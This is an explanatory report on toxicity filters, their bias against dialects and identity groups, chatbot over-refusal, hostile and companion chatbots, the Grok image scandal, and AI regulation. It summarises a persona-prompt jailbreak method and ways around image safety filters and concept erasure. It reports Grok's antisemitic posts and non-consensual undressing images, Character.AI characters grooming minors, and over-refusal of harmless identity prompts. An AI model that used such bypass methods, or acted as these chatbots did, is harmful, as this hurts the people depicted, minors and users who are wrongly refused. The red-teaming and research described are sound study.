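Detoxification relies on these labels and classifiers, so it can teach a language model to avoid the same harmless words. Welbl and colleagues tested this by removing every document that scored above a threshold from the training data of a model with 1.4 billion weights. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. The toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.44 to 0.17, and adding a filter on the model's output lowered it to 0.01.

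The human ratings made this success look less complete. Raters agreed that all the methods reduced toxicity, but after strong detoxification, they judged most of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Identity words caused many of these false positives. Among the most strongly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". When toxic outputs are rare, many high scores will be false positives anyway, but rarity alone would not concentrate them on one group.

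The same study compared prompts in AAE with prompts in White-aligned English, the researchers' term for English typical of white American users. The first two rows give toxicity probabilities from Perspective. The last two give the average human rating of single continuations, from 0 to 1, so the figures are comparable only between the two columns, within a row.

| Measure | Model | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
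|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Untreated | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Perspective | Strictest training filter | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Human raters | Untreated | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Human raters | Strictest training filter | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scores the model's responses to African American English as more abusive. The human raters saw no clear difference, though they judged only 100 texts for each combination.

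Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text, and the decline was largest for text by or about marginalised groups. The untreated model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors equally well, while the filtered models did worse on sentences about actresses. When Perspective both filters the training data and scores the model's output, the scores don't show this damage, because a model that has stopped writing about gay people gets a better score.

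Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured such losses with perplexity. For a text of n tokens it is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token that really comes next. A model that was always torn evenly between 20 tokens would have a perplexity of 20. Xu and colleagues applied several detoxification methods to a medium-sized GPT-2 and tested it on harmless tweets. PPLM, which steers the model with a toxicity classifier, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. On those tweets, the model on average gave the correct next token less than a quarter of the probability it had given before.

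Some of the rise in perplexity probably isn't due to bias, since the classifier was trained on online comments and the test used tweets, but that mismatch applies to both groups of tweets. The researchers also compared tweets in African American English (AAE) with White-aligned versions of the same content, and perplexity again rose disproportionately for AAE. The untreated GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times higher on the AAE versions. With GeDi, another method that steers the model's choice of words, the ratio rose to almost 400 at the strongest setting shown, where the model was practically useless for the dialect.

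These losses matter to people who want to talk about themselves. Xu and colleagues cite Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that in 2018 would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### Newer models

The models in both experiments were small and had no preference training, so the exact figures are weak evidence about a 2026 chatbot. More recent tests cover guardrails, which are separate models that check prompts and answers, and over-refusal, in which a chatbot turns down a harmless request.

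In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guardrails on web sentences that at least one training-data filter had flagged. Llama Guard marked 38.1% of the sentences about transgender people as unsafe, against 21.5% of those about cisgender people. The figures for women and men were 30.1% and 19.4%. Part of these gaps may be justified, because the comparison did not adjust for the large amount of online pornography and sex advertising that mentions women and transgender people. In a sample of 500 sentences, two student annotators would have kept 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. That overstates the usual error rate, because the researchers picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

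Some models also still refuse harmless prompts about identity. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff (2026)* reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latino people. The disparities were often much larger in small and regional models than in the most capable ones.

Refusals have mostly fallen across model generations, which is encouraging. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models a persona, such as a Black or a Christian person, and asked them to rate how offensive a text was. Llama2-13B refused 87% of the time, Llama3.1-8B 6%, and Llama3.2-3B almost never. Refusals rose in Google's Gemma, from 0.2% for the first-generation 7B model to 13% for the second-generation 9B model. Black personas led to the most refusals on average, followed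 by white personas, which suggests that these models were reacting to any mention of race. The choice of model and task affected refusal rates more than the persona did.

Bias against African American English (AAE) may be harder to fix. *Dialect vs Demographics (2026)* cites estimates that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), often give AAE lower scores than other text. A chatbot could therefore learn to avoid the dialect even without a toxicity filter.

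### Can better labels shrink the trade-off?

Welbl and colleagues thought the trade-off was "not necessarily unavoidable", and there is good evidence for this from classifiers. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages containing the over-represented identity words to a classifier's training data. Its score on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on test sentences about identity groups and barely changed on ordinary comments (0.960 before and 0.959 after). Adding the same number of random passages did not help.

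Better instructions to annotators can help too. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them it was probably in AAE. However, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection (2022)* warns that such hints sometimes reinforce annotators' prejudices.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) studied the text filters of image generators, using a language model to rewrite 4,616 prompts in five English dialects. One popular filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Typing errors that changed the prompts about as much had hardly any effect, so the filter was reacting to the dialects themselves, not just to unfamiliar text.

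Kim and colleagues then retrained the filter's underlying model. When they used only standard English as training data, its false-alarm rates on the dialects differed from its rate on standard English by 11.5 percentage points on average. Replacing 1% of the data with dialect prompts reduced the difference to about 0.1 points. But the test was probably too easy. The harmless prompts came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a separate collection, and the retrained filter told them apart almost perfectly. Real speakers also write less predictably than a language model imitating them.

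Neither team used its fairer classifier to detoxify a language model, so it is unclear how much of the harm that Welbl and Xu found would remain with such a classifier. But in both cases a small amount of well-chosen data removed much of the bias, which makes it hard to defend the bias as necessary for safety.

### Other languages

Developers have done most of this work in English. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the 2020 experiment to 17 languages and more than 60 models. Toxicity tended to be higher in languages with less training data.

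Scoring outputs with Perspective complicates comparisons between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite one study in which it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and another in which it gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A low score in Hindi may mean only that the classifier failed to detect the insult. Perspective's closure will make toxicity harder to measure in smaller languages, since it covers 18 languages and the alternative, Detoxify, covers only seven.

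Gaps also exist within languages. Kim and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service on harmful image prompts in several languages and dialects. It caught 30.0% of them in standard American English and 31.9% in standard German, but 24.1% in Bavarian. It caught 27.7% in standard Arabic and 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. It also missed slightly more harmful prompts in AAE and Jamaican English than in standard American English. Speakers of a dialect can therefore get too much filtering from one system and too little protection from another.

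### The people who label toxic text

Every classifier discussed here depends on people who read abuse and label it. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had bought such labels from Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. They read descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture so that OpenAI could train a classifier to detect them. The workers who spoke to Time said the job had left them mentally scarred, and one described recurring visions. Sama said counselling was available and disputed the workers' account of their workload. Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early.

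In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. More than 180 former Facebook moderators also sued Meta and its contractors in Kenya, and in September 2024 the country's Court of Appeal ruled that Kenyan courts could hear the case. It did not decide whether anyone owed compensation. Because the case concerned social media posts, the ruling helps people who label data for AI developers only indirectly.

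Automated labelling could spare people from reading some toxic text. Constitutional AI already replaces human judgements of harmlessness with a model's, and the models that Zhang and colleagues tested could flag their own toxic sentences. But a model that learned from biased labels may repeat the bias, and people have to read at least a sample to find out. Following the advice to use human labels for new evaluations therefore exposes annotators to toxic text, and how much this harms them depends a good deal on working conditions. Welbl and colleagues put their study through an ethics review, paid annotators by the hour instead of by the item, and included a session on wellbeing in the training. Annotators could switch to other tasks or refuse the work altogether, and some refused it.

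## Where are people still exposed, and what does the law require?

Developers report low toxicity for their main chatbots on standard test prompts. But the best-documented cases of exposure arose when an operator gave a chatbot provocative instructions, when a teenager spent months talking to a chatbot that played the role of a lover, or when an image generator altered photographs on request to make people appear undressed.

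### Hostile chatbots

In March 2016, Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay that imitated a teenager. Tay adapted to its conversations and would repeat phrases on command. Users fed it racist and misogynist material, and within a day it was praising Hitler. Microsoft shut it down after about 16 hours. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users but accepted responsibility for not foreseeing it.

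Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025. xAI said the cause was an update to the software around the underlying model, not a change to the model itself. The update had brought back old instructions for Grok to be blunt, not to worry about causing offence, and to match the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to join in when a thread was hateful.

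Tay picked up abuse from its users, while a few sentences from Grok's own operator were enough to make it antisemitic. Outsiders can't check xAI's explanation, but even if it is true, it isn't very reassuring, because it means the behaviour was already easy to trigger.

In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) measured how much instructions affect toxicity. They assigned ChatGPT 90 personas through the system message, where an operator sets a chatbot's behaviour, and scored more than half a million outputs with Perspective API. Toxicity rose up to sixfold, depending on the persona. Some groups, including certain races, were the target of about three times as much toxicity as others whichever persona ChatGPT was playing, which suggests that the bias came at least partly from the model itself.

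*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a genetic algorithm to write personas. The algorithm kept the descriptions that led to the fewest refusals, then combined and altered them over many rounds. These personas cut refusals of harmful requests by 50% to 70% across several models. The result shows that personas could still weaken safeguards in 2025, but it is only weak evidence about ordinary role play, because these personas were optimised to defeat safeguards.

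### Companion chatbots and minors

A companion chatbot acts as the same friend or romantic partner over weeks or months. In a 2025 survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media, 72% of 1,060 American teenagers had tried one.

Two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI, one of the most popular services, in 2025. Adults using accounts registered to children talked to 50 of its characters for a total of 50 hours. They logged 669 harmful interactions, an average of one every four and a half minutes, and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation. The testers were trying to elicit harmful responses, so the rate for a typical teenager is probably much lower. But the characters should not have responded this way even to a child who was trying to elicit it.

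The best-known lawsuit concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations, some of them sexual, with a Character.AI persona. His mother sued Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle this case and several others, so no court has decided whether the chatbot caused the death. Character.AI had stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in late November 2025.

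In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules, a document of more than 200 pages, allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A better filter would not have prevented these conversations, because it would have followed the same rules. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

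Limits for minors work only if the company knows which users are minors. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour, with an identity check for adults it mistakes for minors. In October 2025, it had announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica, but it later postponed the launch. An adult mode would make errors in age checks more serious, because a check that identifies 95% of minors would still give one minor in 20 access to sexual material that the service previously refused to produce for anyone.

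### How image generators filter

A prompt filter checks the request before the generator runs. It takes little compute, but users can get around it with euphemisms, and Kim and colleagues found that it may misclassify requests written in dialect.

An output classifier checks the finished picture. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando and colleagues (2022) worked out how Stable Diffusion's classifier operated. It converted the picture into a list of numbers and measured how closely that list matched the lists for 17 stored concepts. If any match exceeded a threshold, the user got a black image. All 17 concepts were sexual, so the filter did not screen for violence. Because the model is open, users can also delete the filter.

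Concept removal changes the generator itself. Image generators of this kind, called diffusion models, start from random noise and remove it step by step. At each step the model predicts the noise in the current image x, written ε(x, c) with a prompt c and ε(x) without one. To erase a concept c, Gandikota and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, retrain the model so that its prediction for c becomes

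ε(x) − η [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

where the values of ε come from the original model and η sets the strength. The bracket is the direction in which the concept pulls the picture, and the minus sign makes the new model move the other way. But Pham and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, recovered supposedly erased concepts from several such models by searching for unusual inputs, without touching the weights. As with detoxified language models, much of the "removed" ability was still there.

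Unfiltered generators can produce disturbing pictures that nobody explicitly asked for. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) tested an early Stable Diffusion model on 4,703 prompts from real users, few of which contained openly offensive words. The model produced inappropriate images, including sexual and violent ones, 39% of the time. This is far above the rate for ordinary use, because the researchers found the prompts by searching for terms related to such content. The paper's method, which steers each step of image generation away from a list of unwanted concepts, reduced the 39% to 9% at its strongest setting. *Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, and 14.6% of the images were unsafe. The models in both studies are now old.

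### The Grok image scandal

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and tell Grok to make the person appear undressed. Grok published the result on X, often under the original post. Several governments, including those of India, France, Indonesia and Malaysia, opened investigations, demanded removals or temporarily blocked Grok, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*.

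The most widely cited figure for the Grok scandal, about 23,000 sexualised images of children, is extrapolated from a sample. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over 11 days. It judged 101 of them (0.505%) to be sexualised images of children, and that rate applied to all 4.6 million images gives roughly 23,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), an essay published on 3 December, presents the figure as a minimum number of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) images.

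Allowing for sampling error alone, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. The group's definition of "sexualised" also included underwear and swimwear, so some of the images may not be CSAM in the legal sense. But the estimate covers only 11 days, and even 19,000 would be a very large number for one product in that time.

By 15 January 2026, X had told Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, that it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but kept its investigation open (Ofcom, 2026). Reuters journalists then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, telling it that the person shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and for 29 of 43 later that month. The safeguards had received little investment before the scandal. According to internal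 documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

These images harm viewers differently from the people they depict. A viewer may be shocked or distressed, but can scroll past, block the account or leave X. Those steps don't help the person depicted, who may never have used Grok, so such cases fall on the border between exposure and misuse in the MIT repository. Warnings and age checks also protect only viewers. An output classifier can detect nudity but not whether the person depicted consented.

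Among public figures, the harm to people depicted falls mostly on women. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They connected 50 members with deepfake pornography, and 46 of those were women, about one in six of the women in the parliament. They used "connected" broadly, since only eight members, all women, had manipulated images online at the time. Another 22 appeared on pages that put their biography or portrait next to a link to an undressing tool.

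### Who is bound, and by what

| Law | Who is bound | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users share content, search services, publishers of pornography | Illegal content; for children, also pornography and other harmful material |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines, with extra duties for the largest | Illegal content; for the largest, also wider risks such as harm to minors |
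| EU ban on nudification tools | Companies that supply AI systems or use them professionally | CSAM, and realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Content about suicide; for known minors, also sexually explicit material |
| China's generative AI measures | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Violent, obscene and hateful content, and prohibited political content |

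### The United Kingdom

The Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act does not apply to a chatbot if users can talk only to the chatbot, it does not search the internet, and it cannot generate pornography. Grok's posts on X are covered because users share them with each other. Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok app for creating the same illegal images, though it was considering a case about age checks for pornography. Criminal law covers some of what the Act does not. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already illegal, and since 6 February 2026 it has also been illegal to create or request one without consent.

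Ofcom opened its case against X on 12 January. Its researchers planned to test Grok with their own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. The October update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some accounts without a verified age could still reach pornography on X under specific conditions. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from pornography, without a finding either way. It is now focusing on illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material. After nine months, Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

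Regulatory pressure has had some effect on X without a fine. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X met targets it agreed with Ofcom for reviewing complaints faster, but Ofcom was still worried about hate and terrorist material. In September, Ofcom (2026) told platforms they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

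### The European Union

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, opened a case on Grok on 26 January 2026 and had not decided it by early December. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading verification badges and poor transparency, not for toxic content.

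The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported at the end of August that ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox faced additional obligations under the Act. Companies normally have four months to comply after the Commission classes their service as very large, so the duties would apply from around the end of December.

Data-protection law also applies, since digitally undressing someone in a photograph means processing their personal data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission and the British Information Commissioner's Office are investigating Grok on this basis.

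The newest rule is the ban on nudification tools, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the AI Act. It began to apply on 2 December. A company may not supply an AI system intended to make the banned material. It also may not supply one that foreseeably and repeatably produces such material without major technical changes, unless reasonable and adequate safeguards are in place. The regulation's examples of safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training, and filters on prompts and outputs. The ban on non-consensual material does not cover cartoons or images of people who cannot be identified. It also does not cover private individuals who use the tools for personal purposes, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes them, so national criminal law has to deal with someone who makes a fake nude image of a classmate.

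*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the ban's first day. They had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Mantzarlis and a colleague also uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. This is strong evidence that the safeguards are poor, but it doesn't prove a breach of the ban, which protects identifiable people, because the person in the picture did not exist. Testing with a real photograph would require a volunteer.

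One day of non-compliance is too little to show that the law has failed. The Commission had sent formal questions to Apple, Google and Meta about how they prevent the spread of nudification tools, and one site under Estonian law appeared to have closed, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). But Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban, as its Green party complained (Grüne, 2026).

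The fines may also deter smaller companies less. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification company with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €140,000. Getting app stores, payment companies and web hosts to drop its sites would probably hurt it more.

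### California and China

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human. They must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing these minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual acts. This wording does not seem to cover written sexual role play unless the chatbot urges the minor to engage in such acts. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Operators' first annual reports, which cover suicide prevention, are not due until July 2027, so there is little public evidence yet about compliance.

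China regulates the model before the public can use it. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. Under a technical standard from 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and at most 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The second threshold is a sensible protection against over-refusal, and the British and European laws have no equivalent. Enforcement has been extensive. China's internet regulator said in June 2025 that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 products, in a category that included undressing tools. But the rules also require AI output to uphold "core socialist values", so they block political dissent as well as hate and pornography.

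### New rules, enforcement and free expression

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess its risks, and nobody seriously disputes that child sexual abuse material is illegal. She argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the Act in such a clear case, a new provision is unlikely to help, and enforcement in harder cases, such as disinformation, looks hopeless.

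Shultz and colleagues argue for new rules because existing EU law acts after the harm and relies on victims to find and report images. It also puts its strongest duties on the largest platforms, while most of the images are on small, often offshore sites. They would extend duties to app stores, payment providers and web hosts. American and British rules now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, but EU law sets no fixed deadline.

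The two arguments are mostly about different services. Authorities could already act against X under existing law, so the delay was a failure of enforcement. Without new rules, they could do little about a small nudification site or the standalone Grok app in Britain. The first days of the EU ban suggest that enforcement of new rules will also fall short.

Broad rules can also hold the wrong people liable. In April 2026, while the EU was still negotiating the ban, AlgorithmWatch (2026) warned that it could make open-source developers liable for misuse by others even if they had taken reasonable precautions. The final text partly addresses this concern because it accepts reasonable safeguards and takes into account how a developer releases a system. It is still unclear what counts as reasonable for a model whose safeguards any user can remove.

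PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports that Musk responded to the investigation by accusing the British government of wanting to suppress free speech. This is a weak objection to rules on CSAM or non-consensual sexual images, which are illegal whoever makes them. It is a somewhat stronger objection to blocking X as a whole, and Ofcom cites the effect on free expression as a reason not to seek blocking orders routinely.

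The objection is strongest for lawful content, such as erotica for adults, violent fiction or offensive opinions. A company that can be fined heavily for missing harmful content but not for refusing harmless content will refuse too much, and the people who lose most will often be those whose speech is already misjudged by classifiers. Age checks can also make adults give up their anonymity to read legal material. Governor Gavin Newsom of California accepted a version of this argument in October 2025. On the day he signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots because it might have amounted to a total ban for minors.
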